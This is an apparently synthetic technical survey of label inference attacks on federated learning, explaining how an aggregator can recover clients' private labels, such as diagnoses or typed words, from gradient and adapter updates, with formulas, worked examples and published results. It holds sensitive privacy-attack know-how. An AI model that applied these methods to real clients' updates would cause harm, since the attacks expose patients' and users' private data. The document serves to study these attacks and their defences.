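# Label inference attacks on federated learning clients: how model updates reveal labels, and the classifiers and public data the attacks use

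## Federated learning and what a curious aggregator can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders. Each holder, or client, receives a copy of the shared model, trains it on its own records and sends back a model update, a list of numbers that describes how the model should change. A server, the aggregator, combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it to the clients. Each cycle is called a round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method at Google for phones, whose owners' photos and messages would make good training data but are too private, or too large, to upload. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes this cross-device setting, where very many clients each hold little data, from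 a cross-silo setting, where a few organisations, such as hospitals or banks, each hold a lot.

A label inference attack uses a client's model update to infer labels that the client meant to keep private. A label is the answer that goes with a record, such as the diagnosis for a scan. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the project and concluded that the model weights leaving each provider might contain sensitive information, which an attacker could conceivably extract. The pilot ended after the review, although Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to the technique.

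In a medical project of this kind, the label may well matter more than the input. A chest scan takes a radiologist to read, and most people could do little with one that has no name on it, but the label gives the radiologist's conclusion. Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022) point out in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning* that leaked labels could disclose a person's diseases, and that some medical data come directly from patients' phones. In that case the client is the patient, so a single leaked label reveals that patient's diagnosis.

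Labels are also easier to recover than images. Valadi and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from updates under conditions that favoured the attacker, with each update computed from one image. They obtained partly recognisable pictures from only one of five modern image classifiers at ordinary resolution. In these experiments they gave the attacker the correct labels, because labels are typically straightforward to recover from small batches in which no two examples share a class. An attacker could therefore learn a hospital's diagnoses even without being able to reconstruct its scans.

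### One round, and what arrives

Two protocols dominate the literature, and they differ in how much work a client does before it reports. Write $w_t$ for the parameters of the shared model at the start of round $t$, that is, all the adjustable numbers in it. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ records, the clients taking part hold $n$ between them, and $F_k$ is the model's average error, or loss, on client $k$'s records. In FedSGD the client computes one gradient, which gives for every parameter the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. The aggregator then takes a weighted average and makes one step against it, of a size set by the learning rate $\eta$:

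$$g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Each client sends the aggregator its exact, complete $g_k$, which has as many entries as the model has parameters. One of the small digit-recognition networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 parameters, whereas identifying one digit out of ten takes less than four bits. The original version of FedSGD computes the gradient over all of a client's data, but in papers on attacks the client often uses a single batch, a small subset of its records.

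In FedAvg the client does more before it reports. It splits its records into batches of size $B$, goes through the whole set $E$ times (each pass is an epoch), and takes a step after every batch $b$, starting from $w = w_t$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

After $u_k = E\,n_k/B$ such steps it sends back the parameters it has ended with, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the aggregator averages these:

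$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

FedSGD is the special case of FedAvg in which each client trains for one epoch on a single batch containing all its data. FedAvg needs far fewer rounds, which helps when phones have slow connections. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes FedAvg as the most widely used way of combining updates. An attack that works only on FedSGD is therefore of limited practical interest.

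No gradient reaches the aggregator under FedAvg, but it can make a substitute. It knows $w_t$, having sent it out, and it has just received $w_{t+1}^k$. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, divide the difference by the learning rate and the number of steps, and call the result a pseudo-gradient:

$$g'_k = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}^k}{\eta\, u_k}$$

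If the client used plain gradient descent, $g'_k$ is exactly the average of the gradients it computed. This is hard for an attacker to use because each gradient was computed on a different model, and the aggregator sees only the first and last models. For example, a client with 600 records, batches of 50 and five epochs takes 60 steps, so the aggregator doesn't see the 59 models in between. Chen and Vikalo (2024) note in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* that many real systems also use momentum, or add a term to the loss that stops clients from drifting apart, and then the parameter change is no longer proportional to any average of gradients of the plain loss.

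McMahan and colleagues were aware from the start that updates could leak information. They observed that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. But they also noted that if the inputs are sparse word counts and the client sends its total gradient, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user has typed. Even an update that contains much less information than the data may reveal a label, because a label is very little information.

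### The honest-but-curious aggregator

Most work on these attacks assumes an honest-but-curious aggregator, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private facts from what it receives. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning (2019)* defines such a server as one that can inspect every message sent to it but cannot tamper with training. It cannot alter the model, the loss or the training procedure, and it has no access to the client's device. Clients cannot detect the attack because the server behaves normally.

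Label inference is less accurate when the aggregator is restricted to passive attacks. *Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) attacked clients that were training models on graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another, to infer each client's mix of labels. It compared a passive attack with an active one, in which the server shrinks the model's parameters before sending them out. Only the active attack recovered the mix almost perfectly throughout. But tampering harms the model's accuracy and clients can detect it, which is a fair reason to worry more about the passive aggregator when a reputable operator runs the system.

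This aggregator has the architecture and parameters of the shared model. It also has each client's update and, since the average is weighted, normally the number of records behind it. Papers differ on whether it knows the client's learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Feng and colleagues assume that it does, arguing that any participating client has these settings and could pass them on. Chen and Vikalo also assume that the attacker knows all three, but not the client's data distribution. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) say that a server typically lacks local training details in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that rebuild training data from gradients. They rank assumptions from 0, for what any server has, to 5, for outright tampering, and put knowledge of these details at 3.

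How much the aggregator knows about a client's training settings probably depends largely on who configures the run. In McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, every client uses the same batch size, epoch count and learning rate, and an aggregator that wrote the configuration knows all three. Hospitals that tune their own training may never disclose their settings. An attacker without these numbers still has the direction of the parameter change and lacks only its scale.

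The aggregator must also know which client sent each update. Averaging does not require this, and McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. Attack papers generally assume that the aggregator can link each update to its client and see each update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, prevents the latter by showing the aggregator only the sum of the updates. Differential privacy, a guarantee that comes from clipping updates and adding noise, leaves the updates visible but limits how much one record or one client can change them.

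Wainakh and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge, and later papers mostly fit somewhere on their scale. At the lowest level, the attacker has only the updates. This describes an eavesdropper on an insecure connection better than an aggregator, which by definition has the model. At the second level, the attacker also has the model and can feed a copy made-up inputs (Wainakh and colleagues used black, white and random images), assign them labels, and record the resulting gradients. At the highest level, the attacker also has public data, often called auxiliary data, which consists of labelled records of the same classes that did not come from the client. The attacker can then run the same experiments with realistic inputs, or simulate entire federated runs to collect updates whose labels it knows, a technique called shadow training. In Wainakh and colleagues' FedSGD tests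 on untrained models, the attacks without public data recovered about 77% to 100% of labels, depending on the data set and batch size, while those with public data recovered more than 98%.

Wainakh and colleagues think suitable public data are easy to find, since labelled data are expensive and developers commonly start from public collections anyway. Du and colleagues consider knowledge of the client's data distribution a strong assumption, though they accept that a server which knows the task can sometimes approximate it, for example with a public set of face photographs when the clients hold faces. McMahan and colleagues justified federated learning partly by arguing that public data are a poor substitute for clients' data, since people write differently in chat messages than on Wikipedia, and the photos on their phones are unlike those on Flickr. Where a good public substitute exists,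 there is less reason to use federated learning. However, an attack can work with data that resemble the clients' less closely than a product would need, so the scarcity of good substitutes limits the threat without removing it.

### Three things an attacker may want

The most immediate target is the set of task labels, the labels the shared model is learning to predict, in the batch or batches behind one update. Du and colleagues separate attacks that establish only which classes are present from attacks that also count the examples of each. Neither kind reveals which record carries which label. An attacker who learns that a hospital's batch of 32 scans held three tumours can't identify the patients from that alone. When the client is one person's phone, however, the presence of a label is itself the private information.

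An attacker may be less interested in the labels in one batch than in the client's label distribution, the share of each task label in all of its data. With $T$ classes, this is a list of proportions $p_1, \dots, p_T$ that add up to one. Nakarmi and colleagues give the examples of the share of a hospital's scans that are tumour-positive and the dominant and minor product lines in a retailer's sales. The victim is usually an institution, and the harm is often commercial. When a client computes its gradient over all its data at once, counting the labels behind the update gives the distribution directly. A single small batch gives a rougher estimate. If a tenth of a hospital's scans show tumours, a random batch of 32 will contain about three of them, but one or five would not be unusual.

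Feng and colleagues instead try to infer a speaker's gender from the updates of clients training a model to recognise emotion in speech. The clients never supply gender as a label, and the model has no output for it. An update can reveal gender only if men's and women's voices change the model in somewhat different ways, and the attacker has to learn those differences from speakers whose gender it knows. Evidence is also scarce because each client provides only one example. IEMOCAP, one of the speech collections in the study, contains ten speakers, so a test on it covers only ten people, however many updates they send.

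The sensitive label, which the attacker tries to infer, is a label from the training task in some studies and a fact outside that task in others. Results for one kind are weak evidence about the other.

### Scoring an attack

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of inferred labels that are correct. Suppose a batch holds six normal scans, one pneumonia and one tumour, and the attack infers seven normal scans and one pneumonia. Seven of the eight labels match, so the success rate is 87.5% even though the attack missed the tumour. Per-label accuracy shows the miss because it is calculated separately for each true label. Here it is 100% for normal and pneumonia and 0% for tumour, an average of 67%.

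For a label distribution there is no right or wrong answer, only a distance between the true proportions $p_i$ and the inferred ones $\hat p_i$. The Manhattan distance, $\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$, runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the two distributions lie from their midpoint $m = (p + \hat p)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, \hat p) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \hat p_i \log_2 \frac{\hat p_i}{m_i}$$

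Cosine similarity treats the true and guessed label proportions as vectors and scores the angle between them from 0 to 1, where 1 means they point in the same direction. It can make a poor guess look good. If the true mix is 70%, 20% and 10%, an attacker who knows nothing and guesses a third for each label scores 0.79.

An attack's accuracy should be reported alongside a baseline. If 90 of 100 clients are healthy and 10 have some disease, an attacker who always guesses "healthy" is right for 90% of them without reading any updates. An attack that reads the updates, finds eight of the ten patients and wrongly flags ten healthy clients is right for only 88%. Yet eight of the 18 clients it flags are ill, or 44%, compared with 10% if it picked clients at random. Per-label accuracy ranks the two properly, because the constant guess averages 50% over the two labels and the real attack about 84%.

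*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) tested four attacks that infer a missing personal attribute, such as race or gender, by querying an ordinary, centrally trained model. Always guessing the most common value beat three of the four attacks in three out of four settings. The paper then compared the attacks with a harder baseline, an attacker who has no access to the model and infers the missing value from the person's other attributes and general knowledge of the population. Most of the apparent leakage disappeared in this comparison.

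How much a model update leaks depends on what the attacker already knew, because the leak is whatever the update adds to the best guess the attacker could have made without it. An experiment on Texas hospital records illustrates this, although it did not involve federated learning. Attackers tried to identify Hispanic patients. With 5,000 records to learn from, an attacker without the model was correct for 62% of its top 100 candidates, and one who could inspect the model's internals was correct for 64%. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%.

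Published baselines do not always meet that standard. Wainakh and colleagues compare their attack with a guess that spreads labels evenly over the classes. This suits their experiment, in which chance decides which label dominates a batch, but it would be too easy to beat in a hospital where everyone knows that most scans are normal. A weak baseline can also outperform an attack. In Nakarmi and colleagues' test on one citation network, with clients that each held a single class, a random guess came closer to the truth than their attack did, with a Manhattan distance of 0.94 against 1.20 and a cosine similarity of 0.84 against 0.68. Their Jensen-Shannon figures for the same case favour the attack, 0.081 against 0.620, but two distributions with a Manhattan distance of 0.94 cannot have a Jensen-Shannon figure above 0.47 on the usual scale, so those figures are hard to rely on.

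### The vertical case

Everything so far concerns horizontal federated learning, where clients hold the same kinds of facts about different people. The term "label inference attack" is at least as common in work on vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different facts about the same people, such as a bank and a shop with customers in common. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. Several passive parties hold features but no labels. Each runs its features through its own part of the model and sends the result, an embedding, to an active party, which holds the labels, completes the prediction and returns gradients for the embeddings. The attacker is a passive party that wants the active party's labels, and it may follow the protocol or manipulate it, as *LEA* (2026) notes. It therefore has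 records of the people whose labels it wants, whereas a horizontal aggregator has none. Liu and colleagues found that much of the reported success of vertical attacks comes from features that already line up with the labels, and that accuracy falls sharply once this alignment is broken. Accuracy figures from vertical studies are therefore no guide to what an aggregator can learn from a horizontal client's update.

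## How an output-layer gradient reveals the labels in a batch

If the shared model is a classifier, an aggregator can often infer labels from a small part of a client's update, the part for the output layer. This last layer of the network has a set of weights and usually one bias for each class, and a formula short enough to solve by hand relates their gradients to the labels.

A classifier first reduces each record to a list of numbers $h$, the activations of its last hidden layer. The output layer turns these into one score per class, called a logit, by multiplying them by that class's weights $w_c$ and adding its bias $b_c$. The softmax function converts the logits into predicted probabilities $q_c$ that add up to one. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is low when the true class $y$ gets a high probability:

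$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c, \qquad q_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log q_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Now differentiate the loss with respect to one logit $z_c$. The logarithm of the sum contributes $e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $q_c$ again. The term $-z_y$ contributes $-1$ if $c$ is the true class and nothing otherwise. With $\mathbb{1}[c=y]$ for the one-hot label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. A logit rises one for one with its bias, so the bias gradient is the same number, and the weight gradient is that number times the activations:

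$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_c} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = q_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y], \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_c} = \left(q_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]\right) h$$

Suppose a client has labelled a scan as pneumonia, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.5 for normal, 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.2 for tumour. The three bias gradients are then 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2.

*Unveiling the Shadows* (Zhang, 2025) traces this simple form to the exponential family, a class of probability distributions for which the gradient is always the expected value minus the observed one. Softmax with cross-entropy comes from that family, and developers like the pairing partly because a single subtraction gives the gradient. Some variants only rescale the gradient. For example, dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax also divides the gradient by $\tau$.

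### The sign rule for a single record

A softmax probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so for a batch of one record, the bias gradient is negative for the true class and positive for all the others. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) uses this to infer the label from the position of the one negative entry. The attack requires no public data and no knowledge of the input.

If a network has no output bias, only the weight gradients are available. Each class's weight gradient is its error $q_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]$ multiplied by $h$. If the hidden layer uses an activation function whose output is never negative, such as ReLU or the sigmoid, multiplying by $h$ cannot flip a sign, and the true class is still the one with negative entries. With an activation such as tanh, $h$ contains both positive and negative numbers, so every class's weight gradient does too. For this case, Zhao and colleagues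 compare the directions of the weight gradients. All of them lie along the same line, and the true class's gradient points the opposite way from the rest. With only two classes, though, the gradients point in opposite directions, so the comparison can't identify the true class.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rule 1,000 times on randomly initialised networks, with data sets of 10, 100 and 5,749 classes, and recovered the label every time. An earlier attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), searches for an invented input and label that would reproduce the observed gradient. It found the right label in 89.9%, 83.3% and 79.1% of cases, respectively. But the rule needs a separate gradient for each record, and clients normally send a gradient averaged over many records.

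The sign rule also needs hard labels, which put all the weight on one class. Wang, Liang and He (2024) object in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* that earlier attacks had been tested only on hard labels. Many developers train with smoothed labels, for example 0.9 for the true class and 0.05 for each of two others. If the model gives the true class 0.95 and the others 0.025 each, the gradients are +0.05, −0.025 and −0.025, and the sign rule picks the wrong classes. An attacker who knows the amount of smoothing can correct for it, since smoothing changes only the number subtracted from each predicted probability.

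### From one record to a batch

When a client averages its gradient over a batch of $B$ records, $N_c$ of which belong to class $c$, the one-hot labels average out to that class's share of the batch. Write $\bar q_c$ for the mean probability that the model gives class $c$ over the batch. The averaged bias gradient is

$$\bar g_c = \bar q_c - \frac{N_c}{B}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N_c = B\left(\bar q_c - \bar g_c\right)$$

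In an example with three classes, a batch has four records, with three in class 1, one in class 2 and none in class 3. The untrained model gives every class a probability of 1/3.

| Class | Records | Share of batch | Mean probability | Bias gradient | Recovered count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.333 | −0.417 | 4 × (0.333 + 0.417) = 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.333 | +0.083 | 4 × (0.333 − 0.083) = 1 |
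| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | +0.333 | 4 × (0.333 − 0.333) = 0 |

Class 2 is in the batch although its gradient is positive. A positive gradient means only that the class makes up a smaller share of the batch than the model predicts on average. A negative gradient proves that the class is present, because an absent class's gradient comes only from predicted probabilities, which are positive. An untrained model with $T$ classes predicts about $1/T$ for each, so if the batch has fewer records than there are classes, even one record of a class is usually enough to make its gradient negative. With 100 classes and 32 records, the signs alone identify nearly all the classes present. With five classes and 128 records, a class could have 25 records and still have a positive gradient.

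To count the records in each class, the attacker needs both the gradient's sign and size and the value of $\bar q_c$, which depends on records it has never seen. For an untrained model, $1/T$ is a good guess for $\bar q_c$, but it soon becomes a poor one as the model trains. Suppose the model has learned enough to give the true class a probability of 0.8 and each of the other two 0.1. The same four records now produce gradients of −0.125, +0.025 and +0.1. An attacker who still assumed 1/3 would calculate 1.83, 1.23 and 0.93 records, round these to two, one and one, and so report a class that is absent from the batch, for example a tumour that no patient had.

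Counting labels from weight gradients requires a further approximation. Adding up the entries of class $c$'s weight gradient gives the class's errors weighted by each record's total activation, which varies between records. Geng, Mou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, assume that these totals are all close to their mean. They feed made-up inputs to the model to estimate this mean and the predicted probabilities, then solve for the counts. They needed the labels to reconstruct images, and a single wrong label in a batch made reconstruction fail. Earlier work on batches had avoided the counting problem by assuming that no two records shared a label, which would be false for a hospital where most scans are normal.

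### Label Leakage from Gradients

The attack by Wainakh and colleagues, called Label Leakage from Gradients or LLG, set the pattern for counting repeated labels. It works with the sum of each class's output-layer weight gradient, $G_c$, and rests on two properties. If the activations are non-negative, a negative $G_c$ shows that class $c$ is present. And in an untrained model, $G_c$ falls by a roughly constant amount for every record of class $c$ in the batch:

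$$G_c \approx N_c\, m + s_c$$

Here $m$, the impact, is the negative change that one record causes, and $s_c$, the offset, is the positive amount that comes from the probability the model wrongly assigns to class $c$. The published proof of both properties assumes that every record in the batch gives the output layer the same activation vector. Without this assumption, the sign property still holds, because an absent class receives only positive contributions, but the impact is no longer exactly constant. In 1,000 trials with handwritten digits, no absent class had a negative gradient, and 18% of the gradients for classes that were present were positive. After Wainakh and colleagues subtracted their estimated offsets, the correlation between gradient and count exceeded 0.99 in absolute value.

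The algorithm builds a list of labels as long as the batch. It first adds each class with a negative $G_c$ once, and subtracts $m$ from that class's gradient to move it back towards zero. It then subtracts the offsets. Finally, it repeatedly adds the class with the lowest remaining value and subtracts $m$ again, until the list is full.

Attackers with different knowledge run the same algorithm but estimate $m$ and $s_c$ differently. An attacker with only the update estimates $m$ by adding up the negative gradients, dividing by the number of records, and multiplying by $1 + 1/T$, a rule-of-thumb correction. This attacker sets the offsets $s_c$ to zero. An attacker who also has the model estimates $m$ from batches of dummy images that all have the same label, and estimates $s_c$ from class $c$'s gradient on batches containing only other labels. An attacker with public data uses real images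 instead of dummy ones.

The four-record example shows why the offset matters. If the activations add up to 1, each $G_c$ equals the bias gradient in the table. The attacker with only the update estimates an impact of −0.139, when the true value is −0.25, and guesses class 1 for all four records. The attacker who can experiment on the model estimates an impact of −0.222 and an offset of 0.333 for each class, and guesses three records of class 1 and one of class 2. This raises the success rate from 75% to 100% and, more importantly, identifies the rarer class that the first attacker missed.

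Wainakh and colleagues tested LLG on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), pictures of everyday objects in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) and celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour (CelebA, five classes). They used a small convolutional network with random initial weights and batches of 1 to 128 images. Half of each batch came from one randomly chosen class and a quarter from another. The success rate of over 98% with public data under FedSGD held at every batch size, but required ten batches of public images per class. With the update alone, the success rate stayed above 96% on CIFAR-100 but fell to about 75% on hair colour. The algebra predicts this difference, because an untrained model gives each of 100 classes so little probability that ignoring the offset causes little error, whereas with five classes the probabilities are larger and the error is considerable.

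Under FedAvg, with ten local batches, success fell to between 55% and 90%. If the client uses plain gradient descent, a negative sum over all its steps still proves that a class is present, because every step moves an absent class in the same direction. The counts are harder to recover because the model changes between batches. Public images did not always help here either, and the attacker with dummy images did better on both digit data sets. LLG beat random guessing on all four data sets. Its simplest version took 54 seconds to run one set of FedSGD experiments, while DLG took 17.4 hours.

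These figures are dated, and they describe the first round of training on small networks. Wainakh and colleagues found that the attack succeeds less often as the model learns, and that sending only the largest gradient entries can defeat it. Later work has mostly replaced LLG's rule-of-thumb estimates with better ones.

### Solving for all the counts at once

LLG gives each class a single offset, whatever the batch contains. But the probability a model assigns to pneumonia depends on the scan, and may be much higher for a scan of a tumour than for a normal one. Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning*, account for this by estimating a separate set of predicted probabilities for each class.

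The activations come from the update itself. For one record, dividing a class's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives $h$ exactly, because the common factor cancels. For a batch, the division gives a weighted average of the records' activations, which serves as an approximate picture of a typical member of the class. The attacker passes this average through the output layer, which it knows, and obtains $Q_{jc}$, the probability that the model gives class $c$ when it sees a typical record of class $j$. The counts then have to satisfy one linear equation per class:

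$$B\,\bar g_c = \sum_j N_j\, Q_{jc} - N_c$$

The equations are not quite independent, because the gradients over all classes add up to zero. The attacker can make up for this with the batch size, which equals the sum of the counts. Ma and colleagues solve the system with the pseudoinverse, a standard way to find the best fit when equations are redundant or slightly inconsistent. In the partly trained model example, where $Q_{jc}$ is 0.8 for the true class and 0.1 otherwise, solving the equations gives the correct counts of three, one and zero.

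On three image data sets and four kinds of network, the method identified which classes were present with over 99% accuracy and counted the records in each class with over 96% accuracy in most cases. It remained usable with a batch of 4,096 records, and it doesn't require non-negative activations. Chen and Vikalo report that its accuracy falls drastically as the model improves, which is its main weakness.

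Zhang takes a simpler route with two probabilities per class. One, $q_c^{+}$, is what the model gives class $c$ on records that belong to it, and the other, $q_c^{-}$, is what it gives class $c$ on all other records. The count follows without solving a system:

$$N_c = B\,\frac{q_c^{-} - \bar g_c}{1 + q_c^{-} - q_c^{+}}$$

For an untrained model, the two probabilities are equal and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The attacker estimates both probabilities by running labelled public data through the shared model, which also helps once training has progressed. Zhang compared the three methods on untrained networks, with batches of 32 records for the first two data sets and 256 for CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of the counts.

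| Data and network | Activation | Wainakh and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | Sigmoid | 97.3% | 88.0% | 100% |
| MNIST, LeNet | Tanh | 16.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | ReLU | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | ELU | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | ReLU | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | SELU | 0.5% | 83.2% | 95.1% |

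LLG fails where activations can be strongly negative, as expected from its proof. The measure is stricter than the attack success rate because it divides the number of matching labels by the number of distinct entries in the true and inferred lists combined. An attacker who gets seven of eight labels right scores 78% on this measure, compared with an attack success rate of 87.5%. The comparison also somewhat favours Zhang's method, which had 100 public images per class from the same source as the client's data, while LLG had only dummy inputs.

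The gap widens with even a little training. After one pass through the data at a low learning rate, with batches of 64 to 1,024 images, LLG scored between 31% and 36%, Ma and colleagues' method between 85% and 90%, and Zhang's between 90% and 97%. An attack that works on an untrained model may therefore be of little use after slight training, unless it can estimate well what the model now predicts.

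### Records with several labels

Softmax assumes that each record has exactly one label. A patient can have both pneumonia and fluid on the lungs, and for such multi-label tasks developers usually give each label its own yes-or-no output. The sigmoid function turns each logit into a separate probability, and the loss adds up a binary cross-entropy for every label, with $y_c$ equal to 1 if the record has label $c$ and 0 if not:

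$$q_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_c}}, \qquad \ell = -\sum_c \left[ y_c \log q_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-q_c) \right], \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_c} = q_c - y_c$$

The gradient is again the prediction minus the label, and its average over the batch is again the mean prediction minus the share of records that have the label. But the probabilities no longer have to sum to one, so the attacker has a separate equation for each label and can't infer the total number of labels from the batch size. Eight patients, for example, may have three diagnoses between them or twenty.

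The sign rule is much weaker with sigmoid outputs. An untrained sigmoid output starts at about one half, however many labels there are, so a label's gradient is negative only if more than half of the batch has that label. Suppose two of eight patients have pneumonia and five have fluid on the lungs. The gradients are +0.25 and −0.125, so the sign reveals only the fluid. The attacker can still recover the counts as easily as before, since 8 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 2 and 8 × (0.5 + 0.125) = 5. If the client's software also averages the loss over the labels, as some does by default, the attacker must first multiply the gradients by the number of labels. The bias gradients don't show whether the two pneumonia patients are among the five with fluid.

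### When the labels are words

A language model that predicts the next word is a classifier with one class for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The label at each position is whatever the user typed next, so recovering the labels means recovering the text. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) demonstrated this on the next-word model used by Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has a dictionary of 9,502 words and was extracted from the app. Over a whole message, the bias gradient for a word is the sum of the probabilities the model gave it at each position, minus the number of times the user typed it. The gradient is therefore positive for any word the user never typed, and a single use makes it negative if the word's probabilities add up to less than 1.

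They trained the model on the sentence "learning online is not so private" with a learning rate of 0.001. Exactly six output biases stood out, one for each word, with changes between 0.000994 and 0.000998. Each change is the learning rate times one minus the word's predicted probability, which was very small. (The paper prints the changes as negative, although a step of gradient descent would raise these biases.) In larger tests, they used 16 to 256 four-word sentences from real text messages. Neither the amount of text nor longer local training much affected how well the attack recovered the words. Its main limit was words missing from the dictionary.

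The attack can miss common words because it relies on the sign of the gradient. If a user types 1,000 words and the model gives "the" an average probability of 4%, the expected count is 40. If the user typed "the" only 30 times, its gradient is positive and the attack misses it. The name of an illness might have an expected count of 0.01, so a single mention makes its gradient negative and reveals the word. The attack is therefore most reliable for rare words, which are likely to be the most sensitive.

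Bias gradients don't reveal word order, but Suliman and Leith recovered much of it. They had the client's updated model generate sentences using only the recovered words, then kept the sentences whose probability the update had raised most. Google has since changed the system, and its 2023 paper *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* reports that all of Gboard's next-word neural models now have differential privacy guarantees.

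The gradients of a language model's input word vectors can leak words too, much as McMahan and colleagues warned. If the model stores these vectors separately from its output layer, the attack in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (2022) identifies the set of words in a batch by finding which vectors have non-zero gradients. This set doesn't show how often each word occurs, but the output layer's gradient can give counts.

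### When the client sends only adapters

Clients rarely retrain a whole large language model. More often, they freeze it, train small added modules called adapters, and send only those. The most common kind is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which keeps a layer's weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that an input $x$ gives the output $u = xW + xAB$. The number of columns in $A$, called the rank, is typically between 1 and 64. If the output layer is frozen, the client sends no gradient for it, so the aggregator cannot apply the formula for counting labels.

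The label error has not vanished, however, because training still has to pass it down to the adapters. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $u$. For a single token, meaning one word or word fragment, the adapter gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial B} = (xA)^{\top}\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A} = x^{\top}\delta B^{\top}$$

As *VeilTune* (2026) describes, $B$ starts at zero, so at the first step only $B$ has a nonzero gradient. Each row of that gradient is a multiple of $\delta$. If the adapted layer feeds straight into an output layer with a few classes, $\delta$ is the sum of the classes' known weights, each multiplied by that class's error $q_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]$. With at least three classes, an attacker could in principle solve for the errors up to a common factor and pick out the class whose error differs in sign from the rest. This is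 the easiest case, but LoRA modules usually sit deeper, inside the attention layers. The computation between them and the output depends on the private text, so no comparably simple formula applies.

Work on conventional networks suggests that hiding the output layer protects labels only weakly if other full layers remain visible. *GDBR* (2024) starts from the gradient of an early layer and works forward through the known weights to estimate the gradient of the logits. It recovers over 80% of labels, but assumes that the records in a batch produce similar features and predictions. LoRA exposes far less than a full layer, so this result does not apply to it directly.

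The 2026 attacks on adapters mostly try to recover the text itself, which in next-word training includes the labels. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies an honest-but-curious server and a different type of adapter, a small bottleneck network. One of these adapters sits directly after the word vectors. Since those vectors are frozen and public, the server can test every word in the vocabulary against that adapter's gradient to see whether the word was in the input. The server then assembles the words into sentences, which matched the originals almost perfectly in batches of up to 128 texts. The attack does not apply directly to LoRA.

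With LoRA, the rank seems to limit what an attacker can recover. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) explain in *MineGrad* that an existing attack, DAGER, can recover text from LoRA gradients only if the batch contains no more tokens than the rank. That could be a message or two at rank 64, and less than a full sentence at rank 8. *MineGrad* removes this limit by having the server tamper with the pretrained model before clients download it, which an honest-but-curious aggregator would not do. A passive aggregator that sees only LoRA updates from ordinary batches is therefore in a much worse position than one that sees the output layer.

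That protection often disappears when the task is to classify text instead of continuing it. A pretrained language model has no output for "urgent" or "depressed", so developers commonly add a new classification layer, which clients have to train. Sami and colleagues make this layer trainable alongside the LoRA matrices. If clients send its gradient too, the aggregator can count labels as before, because the new layer has only a handful of classes. *VeilTune* describes how to avoid a new layer by phrasing the task as a sentence with a gap and assigning each class a word that the frozen output layer already has an output for. The class label then becomes a word label, and the client only needs to send the adapter.

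Some systems do the reverse and expose only the output layer. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), clients freeze an image model except for its final layer, train that layer for one local pass in batches of 128, and send only that layer. They use the Adam optimiser and restart it each round. Adam's first step is almost the same size for every parameter, whatever the size of its gradient. A client with 128 images or fewer takes only that step, so each output bias moves up or down by about 0.001. The aggregator can still use the signs of these changes to prove that some classes are present, but it can't count the labels because the changes no longer reflect the gradients' magnitudes.

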